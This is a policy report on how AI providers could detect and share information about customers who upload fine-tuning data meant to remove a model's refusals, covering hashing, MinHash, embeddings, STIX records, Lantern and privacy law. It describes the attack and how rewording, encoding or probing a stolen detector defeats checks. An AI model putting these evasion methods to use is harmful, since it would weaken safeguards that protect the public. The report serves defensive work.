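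About 99.6% of Amazon's matches were wrong, but its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flagged, was far lower. Amazon scanned billions of items, and if the total was at least two billion, the rate was below 0.06%. Known abuse images are so rare in web data that even this low rate produced about 250 false matches for every real one.

The false matches took up reviewers' time but did not implicate any customers, because the images came from the public web and not from customers' accounts. Amazon has people verify matches on its photo-storage service, where a match does point to a customer. It reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts on that service in 2025. Fine-tuning is more like photo storage, since every uploaded file belongs to a customer.

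### From pictures to training files

There is no publicly known database of hashes for malicious training data. To build one, providers would first have to decide what to hash.

Hashing whole files is the simplest method but also the weakest, because shuffling the lines or changing the layout changes the hash. If A instead hashes each example separately, the order no longer matters. The layout doesn't matter either, as long as the providers agree on which fields to keep and how to treat capital letters, spaces and punctuation. Without that agreement, A and B would compute different hashes from the same conversation.

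The providers would also have to agree on what counts as one example. If Norwell's owner adds the same instruction to the start of all 1,000 conversations, every hash of a whole conversation will change, but hashes of each question together with its answer will not. Hashing smaller pieces would cause false matches, because many customers' files contain messages like "Thanks, that worked." PDQ's quality score deals with the equivalent problem in pictures, and a text database could similarly refuse very short entries.

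Provider A should submit only the 100 harmful examples. Egler and colleagues padded their attack file with examples from HelpSteer, a public collection, so if a provider submitted the whole file, the database would flag every honest customer who trained on the same HelpSteer examples.

Hashes also only partly conceal the text they represent. Nobody can turn an ordinary hash back into a long text, but anyone who already has the text can compute its hash and look it up. An attacker who obtained the shared list could check a training file against it and alter every example that matched. NCMEC sends its list to the participating companies, so all 78 of them must keep it secure. GIFCT has members query its database instead. Provider A could choose either design. Central queries would make the list easier to protect, but the operator would learn something about the files that each provider's customers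 upload.

### MinHash and Jaccard similarity

Changing a single word of an example defeats an ordinary hash. MinHash is a kind of fingerprint that can survive small changes. It estimates how much two sets overlap, using a measure known as Jaccard similarity. This is the number of items that the sets share, divided by the number of different items in the two sets combined. For sets X and Y:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

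Identical sets have a similarity of 1, and sets with nothing in common have a similarity of 0. A provider can compare two training files by treating each example as an item in a set, or compare two examples by treating each short run of words as an item.

MinHash estimates the overlap without comparing the sets directly. A program uses the same hash function to assign a random-looking number to every item in both sets, and keeps only the smallest number from each set. The probability that the two smallest numbers match is the Jaccard similarity, because every item in the combined sets has the same chance of getting the smallest number, and the two numbers match only if that item is in both sets.

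One such comparison gives a yes or a no, which is a poor estimate. So the program repeats the process with, say, 100 different functions and stores the 100 results as a signature. The share of positions where two signatures agree is an estimate of the similarity. For two sets with a similarity of 0.8, about 80 of the 100 positions will agree, typically give or take 4.

Comparing every new signature with every entry in a large database would be slow. To save time, the program divides each signature into b bands of r numbers, and retrieves only those entries that agree with the new signature on every number in at least one band. If the similarity is s, the probability that a particular band agrees completely is s^r. The probability that it doesn't is 1 − s^r, and the probability that all b bands fail to agree is (1 − s^r)^b. So:

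match probability = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of 5 numbers each (b = 20, r = 5), a single band agrees with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33, when the similarity is 0.8. The chance that all 20 bands fail to agree is about 0.0004, so the program finds the match 99.96% of the time. At a similarity of 0.3, a single band agrees with probability 0.0024, and the program finds a match about 5% of the time. At a similarity of 0.5, it finds a match close to half the time.

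A provider can tolerate the stray matches at low similarity because it doesn't have to act on them. Once the program has retrieved an entry, it can compare the two full signatures. Two sets with a similarity of 0.3 will agree at about 30 of 100 positions, which is easy to distinguish from the roughly 80 expected at a similarity of 0.8.

### Comparing examples instead of files

Whole-file comparison fails when the harmful examples are a small part of a large file. Suppose the database holds 100 known harmful examples, and a customer uploads a file of 5,000 examples that includes all of them. The two sets share 100 of 5,000 distinct examples, so their Jaccard similarity is 100 / 5,000, or 0.02. With 20 bands of 5, the chance of a match is about 1 in 16 million.

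Looser settings would hardly help. With 50 bands of 2 numbers, the customer's file would still match only 2% of the time, while two sets with a similarity of 0.3 would match 99% of the time, which would bring in many irrelevant files.

Comparing each example separately finds all 100. Each copied example has a similarity of 1 with its database entry, so the match is certain regardless of the other 4,900 examples. The useful measure for a file is therefore the share of the known set that it contains, which is 100 out of 100 here. Jaccard similarity is low only because it also counts the rest of the file.

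Norwell's second attempt, with only the harmful examples reworded, exposes a different fault in whole-file comparison. The harmless data determines the score because it makes up most of the file. The old and new files share 900 of their 1,100 distinct examples, so their similarity is 0.82 and they would almost certainly match. But an honest company that combined the same 900 support conversations, from a public collection, with 100 of its own would get the same score. If the owner had instead kept the harmful examples and replaced the harmless ones, the similarity would be only 0.05, and the match would almost certainly fail.

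If a provider matches each example separately, a file of 5,000 examples needs 5,000 searches instead of one, and each search could produce a false match. The provider could therefore require several matches before a person looks at the file. If the threshold were five, Norwell would have to reword at least 96 of its 100 examples to stay under it.

### Why rewording works so well on text

MinHash tolerates only light editing. A harmful example of 50 words contains 48 overlapping runs of three words. Changing one word in the middle alters three of those runs, so the two versions share 45 of 51 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.88. The table shows how quickly similarity falls as the attacker changes more words, spaced evenly through the text, with the same 20 bands of 5.

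| Words changed, out of 50 | Jaccard similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | Over 99.99% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 1.3% |

An attacker who changes every fifth word will almost always avoid a match, and a language model can easily make far greater changes. Shorter runs or looser bands would catch more altered copies but would also match more innocent text that uses the same phrases.

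Putting the text into a code or translating it into another language defeats MinHash altogether. The coded training data that Youstra and colleagues studied, for example, would share essentially no runs of words with the plain version. A database could store each harmful example in several known codes and languages, but an attacker can invent a new code, and the model will learn it during training.

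Hash matching handles altered images better than altered training data. Someone who edits an abuse image to avoid detection still needs it to look like the original, and a perceptual hash roughly measures that resemblance. A training example only has to teach the model something, and many different texts can teach the same thing, so Norwell's owner has no reason to keep the original wording.

Abuse images also recirculate widely. NCMEC found that only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies reported in 2025 were unique. Images of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years, so an entry in such a database can produce matches for decades. There is no evidence that attack datasets circulate like this, and an attacker can generate a new one whenever an old one stops working.

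GIFCT's experience with text supports the same conclusion. Thorley describes how GIFCT began hashing PDFs of attackers' manifestos and propaganda with TLSH, a fingerprint used to measure how similar two texts are. Manifestos suit this method about as well as any text could, because people share them more or less unchanged. Yet the database held about 200 such texts in March 2023 and about 200 at the end of 2024, out of 408,000 items. The small number may reflect GIFCT's narrow criteria more than any failure of the technology, but it means that the largest comparable exchange has little experience of matching text.

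Exact hashes and MinHash still take little compute, and they should catch a customer who sends the same rejected file to several providers or downloads a ready-made attack dataset and uploads it unchanged.

### What embeddings add, and what they may leak

Embeddings are the best available answer to rewording. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program usually compares two embeddings, u and v, by the angle between them:

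cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If Norwell's owner rewords an example but keeps its meaning, the new embedding should stay close to the old one, even if the two versions share no phrases. A model trained on several languages can often match a translation to the original too.

The table compares the four methods on changes that Norwell's owner could make. The answers for embeddings are rough because they depend on the model and the threshold.

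| Method | Lines shuffled | A few words changed | Thoroughly reworded | Put into a new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole file | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Hash of each example | Finds | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| MinHash of each example | Finds | Usually finds | Misses | Misses |
| Embedding of each example | Finds | Finds | Often finds | Usually misses |

Embeddings produce a kind of false match that hashes don't, because they measure what a text is about more than whether it is harmful. A toxicology course and a poisoning guide can have similar embeddings. Safety training data is a particular problem, because an honest customer might use the same dangerous questions that appear in Norwell's file to train a model to refuse them. Each pair of question and answer would then resemble one of A's entries, even though the customer's answers are refusals. Comparing the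 answers separately would help, since a refusal doesn't resemble a set of instructions. A reviewer would still have to read the matches, and B would need to test the threshold on ordinary customers' files before relying on it.

Embeddings are also harder to maintain than hashes. Embeddings from different models can't be compared, so every provider would have to use the same version of the same model. When the providers replaced that model, they would have to recompute every entry from the original text. A provider that hadn't kept a customer's file couldn't do this, so the entries from that file would drop out of the database.

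The biggest drawback of embeddings is that they can reveal the original text. An embedding is useful because it preserves much of a text's meaning, but researchers have trained models that use that information to reconstruct short passages, sometimes word for word. Perceptual hashes may have a milder form of this weakness. Thorley noted in 2023 that AI systems might be able to reverse some hashing algorithms. An ordinary hash of a long example doesn't carry this risk.

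If A sent B embeddings of Norwell's 100 harmful examples, someone at B, or an intruder in its systems, might recover parts of the dangerous instructions. If A included the 900 support conversations by mistake, it might expose the private messages of uninvolved software users. A central operator could reduce both risks by holding the embeddings itself and answering queries. But B would then have to send embeddings of its customers' files to the operator, and nearly all of those customers would be honest.

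## Sharing attack datasets and descriptions of methods

A fingerprint only helps provider B recognise data that provider A has already seen. If A sends B the text of Norwell's 100 harmful examples, B can also prepare for attacks that use the same method with different wording. But A would then be sending dangerous text to a competitor. A description of the method is safer to send but less useful to B.

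### What B can do with real examples

B can train a classifier to sort new examples into harmful and harmless, using A's examples and a sample of ordinary customers' data. The classifier may learn features that remain when the text is reworded, such as an assistant answering a dangerous question in full. But with only 100 examples by one author, it might learn that author's habits and miss the next attacker. B would probably gain more from ten small datasets by different attackers than from one large one, so the exchange becomes more useful as more providers contribute.

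B can also test its own service by mixing the 100 examples with 900 harmless ones, submitting the file as a customer would, and seeing which checks catch it. If none does, B can measure how many harmful requests the tuned model no longer refuses. Fingerprints wouldn't work for this test because B can't train a model on them. The results would be rough. If B's filter catches 60 of the 100 examples, its true detection rate for similar examples could be anywhere from about 50% to 69%, and one author's examples are probably too alike for even that range to be reliable.

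Finally, B can search the files it has kept from past customers. It could do this with fingerprints too, but having the text lets it choose its own layout and embedding model and run its new classifier over the old files. Suppose B has 10,000 files of 1,000 examples each, and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless example in 1,000. That is about one false flag per file on average. If these errors fall at random, almost no honest file will have ten or more, while a classifier that catches only half of Norwell's reworded examples will flag 50 in that one file. So B could ask people to read only the files with at least ten flags. In practice the errors would cluster in some honest customers' files, which reviewers would still have to read. A toxicology teacher's file, for example, might trigger the classifier hundreds of times.

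### Full datasets, and three substitutes

The full dataset is the most useful thing A can send. It shows how the attacker mixed harmful and harmless examples, which matters most when the examples look harmless individually but cause damage in combination. Sending it also passes on any dangerous or private content it contains.

A could instead send samples with the dangerous details redacted. Norwell's examples weaken refusals by showing the assistant complying, so B can probably understand the method without knowing whether the instructions work. But redacted text no longer resembles a real upload. A classifier trained on it might learn to detect the gaps, and B would learn little about how its service handles the original by testing with the redacted version.

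In a synthetic reconstruction, A writes new examples that use the same method on safer subjects. This removes the customer's text, and B can use the result for training and testing. However, A might leave out whatever made the original effective. To check, A would have to train a model on the reconstruction and see whether its refusals fall about as much as they do with the original, which means building a second working attack dataset.

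A could also train the classifier and send it to B. B could use it immediately but would make the same flagging mistakes as A. A detector that reads a model's internal activity, like the probe Youstra and colleagues built, would be useless to B unless B hosts the same model.

A detector can leak information about its training data too. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from an American research non-profit, describes how someone with access to a model can test whether a text was in its training data, or use its confidence scores to reconstruct some of that data. MITRE rates both techniques as "feasible", the lowest of its three levels of maturity. A more practical danger is that an attacker who obtains a copy of the detector can reword examples until none triggers it. MITRE notes that this is hard to spot when the attacker has an offline copy. A could keep the detector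 on its own servers and return only a yes or no, but B would then have to send A its customers' files and could not set its own threshold.

| What A sends | What B can do with it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | Train, test and search | Includes all the dangerous and private text |
| Redacted samples | Understand the method, train a rough classifier | No longer resembles a real upload |
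| Synthetic reconstruction | Train and test | May miss what made the original work |
| Detector trained by A | Scan uploads immediately | Repeats A's errors, which B can't inspect |

### Dangerous and illegal material

Some attack datasets contain instructions that could help someone cause serious harm. A can restrict access to them, for example by letting a few named people at B read the examples on an isolated computer that logs their activity, and setting a date for deletion. This slows B down, because its ordinary engineers can't work with the data and its automated systems can't load it. The fewest people will work on the most dangerous datasets, which B has the most reason to prepare for. B's tests are also hazardous, because an attack that succeeds in testing produces a model with weakened safeguards, which B must keep isolated and then delete.

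Some material is illegal to possess or pass on, even if access is restricted. The clearest case is child sexual abuse imagery, which could turn up in a file for tuning an image model. A can't lawfully put such images in a shared dataset, even to help B detect them. The law on text, such as terrorist manuals, varies between countries, so a dataset that is lawful where A is based may be unlawful where B is.

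The available safeguard is a neutral host with legal authority to hold attack datasets. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children already does this for child sexual abuse images and sends companies only the hashes. But a provider can't train or test anything with hashes, and a host for training data would need money, expert staff and, for some material, a change in the law. It would also be an attractive target for intruders because it would hold every provider's attack datasets.

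### Private data, and testing without transfer

Norwell's 900 support conversations might include users' names and account details, and A's contract with Norwell may require A to keep the file confidential. The simplest safeguard is for A to send only the 100 harmful examples, but B wouldn't see how the attacker mixed them with the support conversations. A could try to remove personal details from the conversations automatically, but even good software would miss some. If the conversations contained 2,700 personal details and the software found 99% of them, 27 would remain.

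B can also test its detector without receiving the dataset. It sends the detector to A or to a neutral host, which runs it on the 100 examples and reports how many it catches. This protects the data well but limits what B can learn. If the detector catches 60, B knows it has a problem but can't read the 40 examples it missed to find out why. If A runs the test, B also has to show its detector to a competitor, so a neutral host is more likely to be acceptable to both.

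### Leaks to attackers

The chance of a leak rises with the number of recipients. If each had a 1% chance of leaking a dataset in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten recipients. With 78, the number of companies that receive NCMEC's hashes, it would be 54%. The provider sharing the dataset could change a few words in each recipient's copy to help trace a leak, but it couldn't get the data back.

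The harm from a leak would depend on the dataset. Attackers can easily generate ordinary harmful examples, so a leaked copy of Norwell's 100 would be of little use to them. A dataset that had got past several providers' checks would be far more useful.

Competitors already exchange another kind of attack material. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members of this industry non-profit have shared collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. For a case like Norwell's, A could reasonably send every provider a description of the method and a few redacted samples, and share the 100 examples only with providers that agree to restricted access. More dangerous datasets should stay with A or a host, and other providers should only test against them.

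### Describing a method in STIX and sending it by TAXII

A could describe the method in an email, but security teams that handle many warnings use software that reads a standard format, usually Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX). *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), published by OASIS, the standards body that maintains the format, describes a record as a graph. The nodes are objects such as a threat actor, a piece of malware or a file, and the links show how they are related.

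Several object types would suit Norwell's case. An "attack pattern" describes a method in words. An "indicator" contains a pattern that software can search for, such as a file hash. B can send a "sighting" to report a match, or an "opinion" if it thinks A is wrong. GIFCT's members rarely give such feedback on shared hashes, so the exchange would need to encourage it.

In an OASIS example, the indicator for a malicious internet address includes the organisation that created the indicator, the creation date, the address to search for, the date from which the indicator is valid, and a marking that limits how recipients may handle it. Such markings include the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels for how widely recipients may share information. The creator can also add a confidence score from 0 to 100.

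STIX has 19 types of higher-level object and 18 types of technical observation, but none is specifically for an AI model, a training dataset or a fine-tuning job. Providers could use the general types or agree on an extension, which is STIX's official way of adding fields and new types of object. An extension could record the base model, the training method, the share of harmful examples and how certain A is of the customer's intent.

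However, other companies' software may not be able to read the new fields. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* sets out tests for exchanging data such as indicators, attack patterns, sightings, confidence scores and markings, but a product could pass them all without supporting an extension for fine-tuning. A should therefore put the essential facts in the standard fields as well.

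TAXII, a companion standard, is a protocol for moving STIX records between computers. An operator puts records in a collection on a server, and each member's software regularly checks the server for new ones. Members with permission can also add records. TAXII carries whatever the STIX record contains, so it doesn't need its own field for malicious fine-tuning. The operator can keep separate collections, so descriptions of methods could go to more members than hashes or redacted samples do.

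### What ATLAS and the US playbook cover

STIX defines the format of a record, while the names for methods come from ATLAS. Each ATLAS entry has an identifier, a description and a maturity rating. MITRE publishes ATLAS data in the STIX format, so A's record can refer to an entry. Four entries in the July 2026 version describe methods close to malicious fine-tuning, but none quite fits Norwell.

| ATLAS entry | What fits | What doesn't fit |
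|---|---|---|
| LLM Jailbreak | Includes fine-tuning a model to reduce refusals | Covers this only for open models or attackers with full access to the model |
| Poison AI Model | Includes changing a model's behaviour by further fine-tuning | Describes errors on chosen topics or worse performance, not lost refusals |
| Training Data Poisoning | Includes manipulating fine-tuning data | Mainly concerns tampering with someone else's training |
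| Generative AI | Includes obtaining models fine-tuned to remove safeguards | Concerns getting a model, not training one through a provider's service |

LLM Jailbreak best describes Norwell's aim, and Poison AI Model best describes its means. If A files the case under one and another provider files a similar case under the other, a search for either entry will miss the other case. MITRE could fix this by adding an entry for customers who abuse a fine-tuning service. It added or revised entries every month from March to July 2026, so a later version may already include one. A new entry wouldn't provide a defence by itself. MITRE's separate catalogue of defensive techniques uses digital artefacts to connect attacks with defences, but its page *Poison AI Model* doesn't yet link the attack to any artefacts.

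A method description can also be code that repeats the attack. MITRE (2026) reports that its Secure AI project has built playbooks for simulating attacks, starting with hidden instructions that manipulate an organisation's chatbot. The code lets the user choose which model to test. A similar playbook for malicious fine-tuning would let B test its service without writing the attack itself. It would be nearly as useful to an attacker, so A should restrict it as it would a full dataset.

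The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook on 14 January 2025 for members of its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between government and industry. According to CISA, the playbook explains how members can voluntarily share information about cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, what protections apply, and what the agency does with the information. CISA's announcement doesn't mention fine-tuning. A could try to report Norwell as an incident, but the category may not fit, because Norwell used a paid service and didn't break into anything. The playbook describes a process for sharing, so A would still need a format such as STIX for the record.

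### A sample record

A might send the record below about Norwell's first attempt. The attempt is labeled as a human-reviewed case, so the owner's intent is still in doubt. The dates are invented, and the category depends on an extension that providers would first have to agree on.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Indicator, linked to an attack pattern |
| Created | By provider A, 1 December 2026 |
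| Category | Suspected malicious fine-tuning; nearest ATLAS entries are LLM Jailbreak and Poison AI Model |
| Method | About 10% of a customer-support dataset taught the model to comply with dangerous requests |
| Evidence | A reviewer read all 100 harmful examples and compared the file with the customer's stated purpose; A's own scan raised the first alert, and no other provider had warned A |
| Search pattern | Hashes of the 100 examples |
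| Confidence | 85 out of 100 that the examples train a model to comply with dangerous requests; intent not established |
| Handling limit | TLP:AMBER; safety staff only, not clients; do not reject a customer on this record alone |
| Valid until | 1 June 2027 |

The record leaves out Norwell's name, the text of the examples and the subject of the dangerous requests. B can start looking for the method without these details, and an attacker who obtained the record would learn little about how to repeat the attack.

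The confidence entry needs its explanation because B might otherwise read a score of 85 as an 85% probability that the customer is a criminal. The handling limit needs extra wording because TLP:AMBER normally lets a recipient inform clients who need to know, and a fine-tuning provider's clients could include the attacker.

The expiry date limits how long B keeps searching for hashes that the attacker has probably abandoned, and it limits the harm to honest customers if A has made a mistake. But B's software may not delete the record on that date. EclecticIQ's threat-intelligence software, for example, imports the date as the estimated end of the threat, according to its guide *STIX 2.1 indicator*. If A wants B to delete the hashes, it should say so in the handling limit. The description of the method can stay in use for longer, because it doesn't depend on the wording of the examples.

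## Sharing the identities of banned customers

Provider A's record leaves out Norwell's name because nobody has established the owner's intent. Suppose the owner emails A's support team, admits that the 100 harmful examples were deliberate, and asks how to get them through. The case is now confirmed abuse, so A has a reason to tell B who the customer is. But A knows Norwell only through its account details, most of which are easy to replace or shared with other people.

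### What identifies a customer

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, because the effort depends on the country and on how carefully the provider checks.

| Identifier | How easily a banned customer can replace it | How often innocent people share it |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | In minutes, free | Rarely, except for team addresses such as info@ |
| Phone number | In minutes to a day, cheaply | Sometimes, since operators reassign old numbers |
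| Payment card | In minutes to days, depending on the bank | Sometimes, when colleagues use a company card |
| Network address | In seconds | Very often, in offices, universities and on mobile networks |
| Device | In minutes with a virtual machine, or for the price of a new one | Sometimes, in families and laboratories |
| Organisation | In days or weeks, by registering a new company | Always, if it has more than one employee |
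| Linked accounts | Slowly, because every link has to change | Often, among contractors and former colleagues |
| Owner's verified identity | With difficulty, by borrowing or buying someone else's | Almost never, unless someone stole it |

The network address is the worst of these to share. If 200 of B's next 10,000 honest applicants used an address on A's list, B would have to investigate all 200 to find Norwell. B could require a second match, such as the billing address, which would clear nearly all of them, but Norwell would then escape detection by changing either detail.

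Linked accounts are more useful because an attacker can easily overlook one. They also bring other people under suspicion, since a freelancer who once worked on Norwell's account would be linked to it too.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, has drawn up a list of useful signals for adversarial distillation. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

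- **Prompt signals:** what the requester asks for and what the model produces.
- **Identity signals:** the access key, email address, card, billing address and account age, and whether the requester owns the credentials or got them through a middleman.
- **Network signals:** the internet address, whether it belongs to a company or a home, whether it fits the account's stated location, and any use of anonymising services.
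- **Behavioural signals:** the volume of requests, identical patterns across many accounts, and sudden moves to newly released models.

The behavioural signals would help less against Norwell, which needs only one training job. The other groups of signals still apply, with the training file in place of the prompts. CNAS also describes how "transfer stations", businesses that resell unauthorised access to US models, defeat most of these signals. They replace the user's identity with purchased credentials, route the user's traffic through servers that also carry legitimate business, and mix that traffic with ordinary requests. They can't hide the prompt, because it has to reach the model. A training file also has to reach the provider, so A should send B a fingerprint of the harmful examples even when it also sends a name.

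A provider that shares the name on a banned account may also be reporting a victim, because the attacker may have bought stolen credentials. CNAS cites a lawsuit Microsoft brought in December 2024 against a group that resold stolen credentials for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. If a provider had shared the details of the accounts used in that abuse, it would have reported the companies whose credentials the group stole.

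### Lantern, the closest working model

Lantern is a programme through which companies share warnings about people who sexually exploit children online. The Tech Coalition, an industry association, launched it in 2023 and runs it on ThreatExchange, a data-sharing platform that Meta built. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 31 companies were members at the end of that year. Three were financial institutions and the rest were technology companies, including Meta, Discord and Snap.

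Lantern is open to companies, but not to governments, police, charities or researchers. To join, a company must show that it has staff to investigate warnings by hand and a privacy policy that tells users how it shares their data. It then signs a legal agreement with the other members and goes through training and a compliance review every year. One of the 26 members in 2024 failed that year's review and had to leave, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

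Members call each warning a signal, which can be a web address, a hash of an image or video, a keyword, or account information such as a username or email address. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effect on human rights before the launch, noted that a signal might also include a person's name, date of birth or gender. A member must review each case manually before uploading a signal, and must label the type of abuse and its severity. Sharing must also be lawful, consistent with the member's published terms, and proportionate to the violation. Members can send a signal to everyone or only to chosen companies.

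In one case, police asked Meta about a man who was sharing abuse images. Meta investigated and sent signals through Lantern, which the payments company Block used to find 18 connected accounts on its Cash App service. Without Meta's context, Block would have struggled to recognise the accounts' payments as suspicious. B would similarly struggle to recognise Norwell Analytics as suspicious without context from another provider, because its application would look like any other start-up's.

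Lantern has no automatic enforcement. A member that receives a signal must treat it as a lead and find a violation of its own rules before it acts. A 2024 pilot shows why this check is needed. One platform sent another the usernames of people it had confirmed were advertising abuse material, and the second platform investigated and acted on 73.5% of them. Even with confirmed offenders and a single partner, about a quarter of the names led to no action, perhaps because a different person had the same username or the offender had done nothing wrong on the second platform.

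| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies enrolled at the end of the year | 26 | 31 |
| Signals shared | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Signals that were account information | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Companies reporting results | 10 | 26 |
| Accounts that recipients acted on | 102,082 | 31,504 |

The number of signals more than tripled in 2025, but account information fell by 87%, to less than 1% of the total. The Tech Coalition wants to reverse that decline by encouraging members to send several details about each offender, which makes a match more likely. Recipients also acted on far fewer accounts, although more companies reported results. Members still learning to use the system may undercount, so the Tech Coalition treats its figures as a minimum.

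A fine-tuning exchange can't use these numbers to judge how accurate shared identities are. A member may close an account because of a matching hash or web address instead of a shared username, and the Tech Coalition doesn't publish how many accounts members later restored. Before the launch, BSR found that some participants doubted the quality of the signals and felt that they often lacked the context needed to investigate. It recommended quality checks, an advisory board and, eventually, outside audits.

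Lantern's rules limit it to child sexual exploitation, so A couldn't use it to report Norwell unless the harmful examples involved that subject. But the rules would cover a customer who tuned an image model to produce child sexual abuse images, and in 2026 the Tech Coalition planned a group for members that offer AI services. A fine-tuning provider could therefore gain experience sharing identities through Lantern before anyone builds an exchange for other kinds of harm.

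### How US banks share names

American banks have a law written to protect this kind of sharing, and Lantern's members do not. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, lets financial institutions tell one another about people and organisations they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. Participation is voluntary. A bank that takes part must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and take reasonable steps to check that the recipient has registered too. If it follows the rules, the law shields it from liability for sharing the information and for not telling the person concerned.

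On 12 June 2026, FinCEN issued new guidance stating that suspected fraud qualifies for information sharing under Section 314(b). The U.S. Treasury gives examples of what banks can exchange, including internet addresses, video footage, and signs that several accounts have similar identifying details. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that banks can share personal details in real time, even if they have no reason to think the suspect is already the recipient's customer. The recipient can use the information to decide whether to open an account. If A and B were banks, A could warn B about Norwell before Norwell applied.

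The protection has limits. Recipients can use the information only against money laundering, terrorist financing and the crimes behind them. Daniel Stipano, a lawyer and former bank regulator quoted in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, pointed out that no court has tested the safe harbour and that customers can still sue over a wrongful disclosure. A later administration could also rewrite the guidance. Here too, a warning is only a lead, and Compliance Alliance's *Heard it Through the FI Portal* notes that a bank doesn't have to report suspicious activity to the government just because another bank asked about it.

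Fine-tuning providers can't use section 314(b), because they aren't financial institutions and malicious fine-tuning isn't money laundering. If Congress wrote a similar law for them, it would have to decide whether to copy the rule on notice. Banks have a particular reason for secrecy, because a suspect who learns of an investigation can move the money. Norwell already knows that A closed its account, so A would reveal much less by telling Norwell about the warning.

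### Matching customers without exchanging lists

Even if a law supports sharing, A may not want to give B a list of its banned customers' names. If A has banned 500 customers and only three ever apply to B, B has no use for the other 497 names. A could hash the names to conceal them, but hashing protects short identifiers much less than it protects long training examples.

Hashing is weak protection because anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that tries a billion a second will recover every phone number on the list within ten seconds. Email addresses are more varied, but an attacker can try the billions that have leaked in past data breaches, or guess likely ones at Norwell's web domain.

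In *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote that companies shouldn't claim or act as though hashing makes personal information anonymous, because a hash still singles out the same person each time it appears, even if nobody works out the original. They cite the FTC's case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that sent its users' hashed email addresses to Facebook. The complaint alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook would undo the hashing, and that Facebook learned who was seeking counselling.

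If A and B combine each identifier with a long, random secret key before hashing it, an intruder who steals the list can't test guesses without also stealing the key. But B has the key, so its staff can still test every possible phone number against the list. An exchange among ten providers would also have ten copies of the key to protect.

Private set intersection removes the need for a shared key. It lets two parties find the entries that their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. One common version, in which only B learns the result, has five steps:

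1. A and B agree on a public method for turning each identifier into a number, h. A then chooses a secret number, a, and B chooses another, b.
2. A raises the number for each banned customer to the power a, keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, and sends the results to B in random order.
3. B raises each result to the power b in the same way.
4. B raises the number for each of its own customers to the power b and sends the results to A, which raises them to the power a and returns them in the same order.
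5. B looks for numbers that appear in both sets.

The method works because the order of the two secret steps makes no difference:

(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a

Suppose the prime is 23, a is 5, b is 7, and Norwell's card becomes the number 3. A computes 3^5, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, and B then computes 13^7, which leaves 9. B also computes 3^7, which leaves 2, and A then computes 2^5, which leaves 9. Both results are 9, so B knows that this customer is on A's list. Another customer, whose card becomes 4, ends at 16 and doesn't match. Anyone could work backwards from numbers this small, but real systems use numbers so large that reversing the steps is impractical for today's computers.

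B learns which of its customers match and how long A's list is, while A learns only how many customers B checked. This is an improvement for the 497 people who never apply to B, but the method has three weaknesses. It finds only exact matches, so "Norwell Data" and "Norwell Data Ltd" would count as different customers unless both providers standardized the names in the same way. It also doesn't verify that B's entries are real customers, so a curious employee could add a rival's clients or a million phone numbers to find out whether A had banned them. An exchange would have to limit and log the number of entries. Finally, a match doesn't show that A was right to ban the customer.

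### What privacy law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. This generally excludes Norwell's company registration number but includes the owner's name, phone number and personal work address. A needs a legal ground under Article 6 to share those details. Consent is a poor choice, because a banned customer can refuse or withdraw it. The most likely ground is "legitimate interests", which requires A to have a genuine purpose, need this data to achieve it, and show that the owner's interests don't outweigh that purpose.

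The regulation's preamble recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. That would help A if Norwell had paid with a stolen card, but less if Norwell paid honestly and lied only about the chatbot. A could find it harder to show that sharing the owner's identity was necessary. If a fingerprint of the harmful examples would let B catch the same upload, A will struggle to explain why B also needed the owner's phone number. A has a better argument if Norwell keeps rewriting its data, because the fingerprint would no longer match.

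Several other rules limit what A and B can do:

- Article 10 restricts the handling of data about criminal offences, so A takes a greater risk by writing that Norwell planned a crime than by writing that it broke A's terms.
- Article 14 generally requires B to tell the owner that it received the data, normally within a month, unless doing so would seriously impair the purpose.
- Article 22 restricts decisions made entirely by software that significantly affect someone, which could include rejecting a person automatically because of a match.
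- The owner can ask to see the data, correct it, and object to its use.

Sending codes instead of names may let A avoid only some of this. The National Law Review describes an EU court ruling on shareholder and creditor comments that an agency had passed to an independent assessor with codes in place of names. The court held that whether such data is personal depends partly on whether the recipient can identify the people. Codes could therefore help with entries that B can't connect to anyone. But the purpose of the exchange is to let B connect some entries to its own customers, and those entries are the ones that affect people.

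The main uncertainty in the United States is the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that restricts when companies can disclose what customers store with them or send through them. It protects the contents of communications more strictly than records such as names and addresses. A provider can generally give those records to another private company, but it needs a specific exception to give them to the government. So A's position could change if a government agency joined the exchange.

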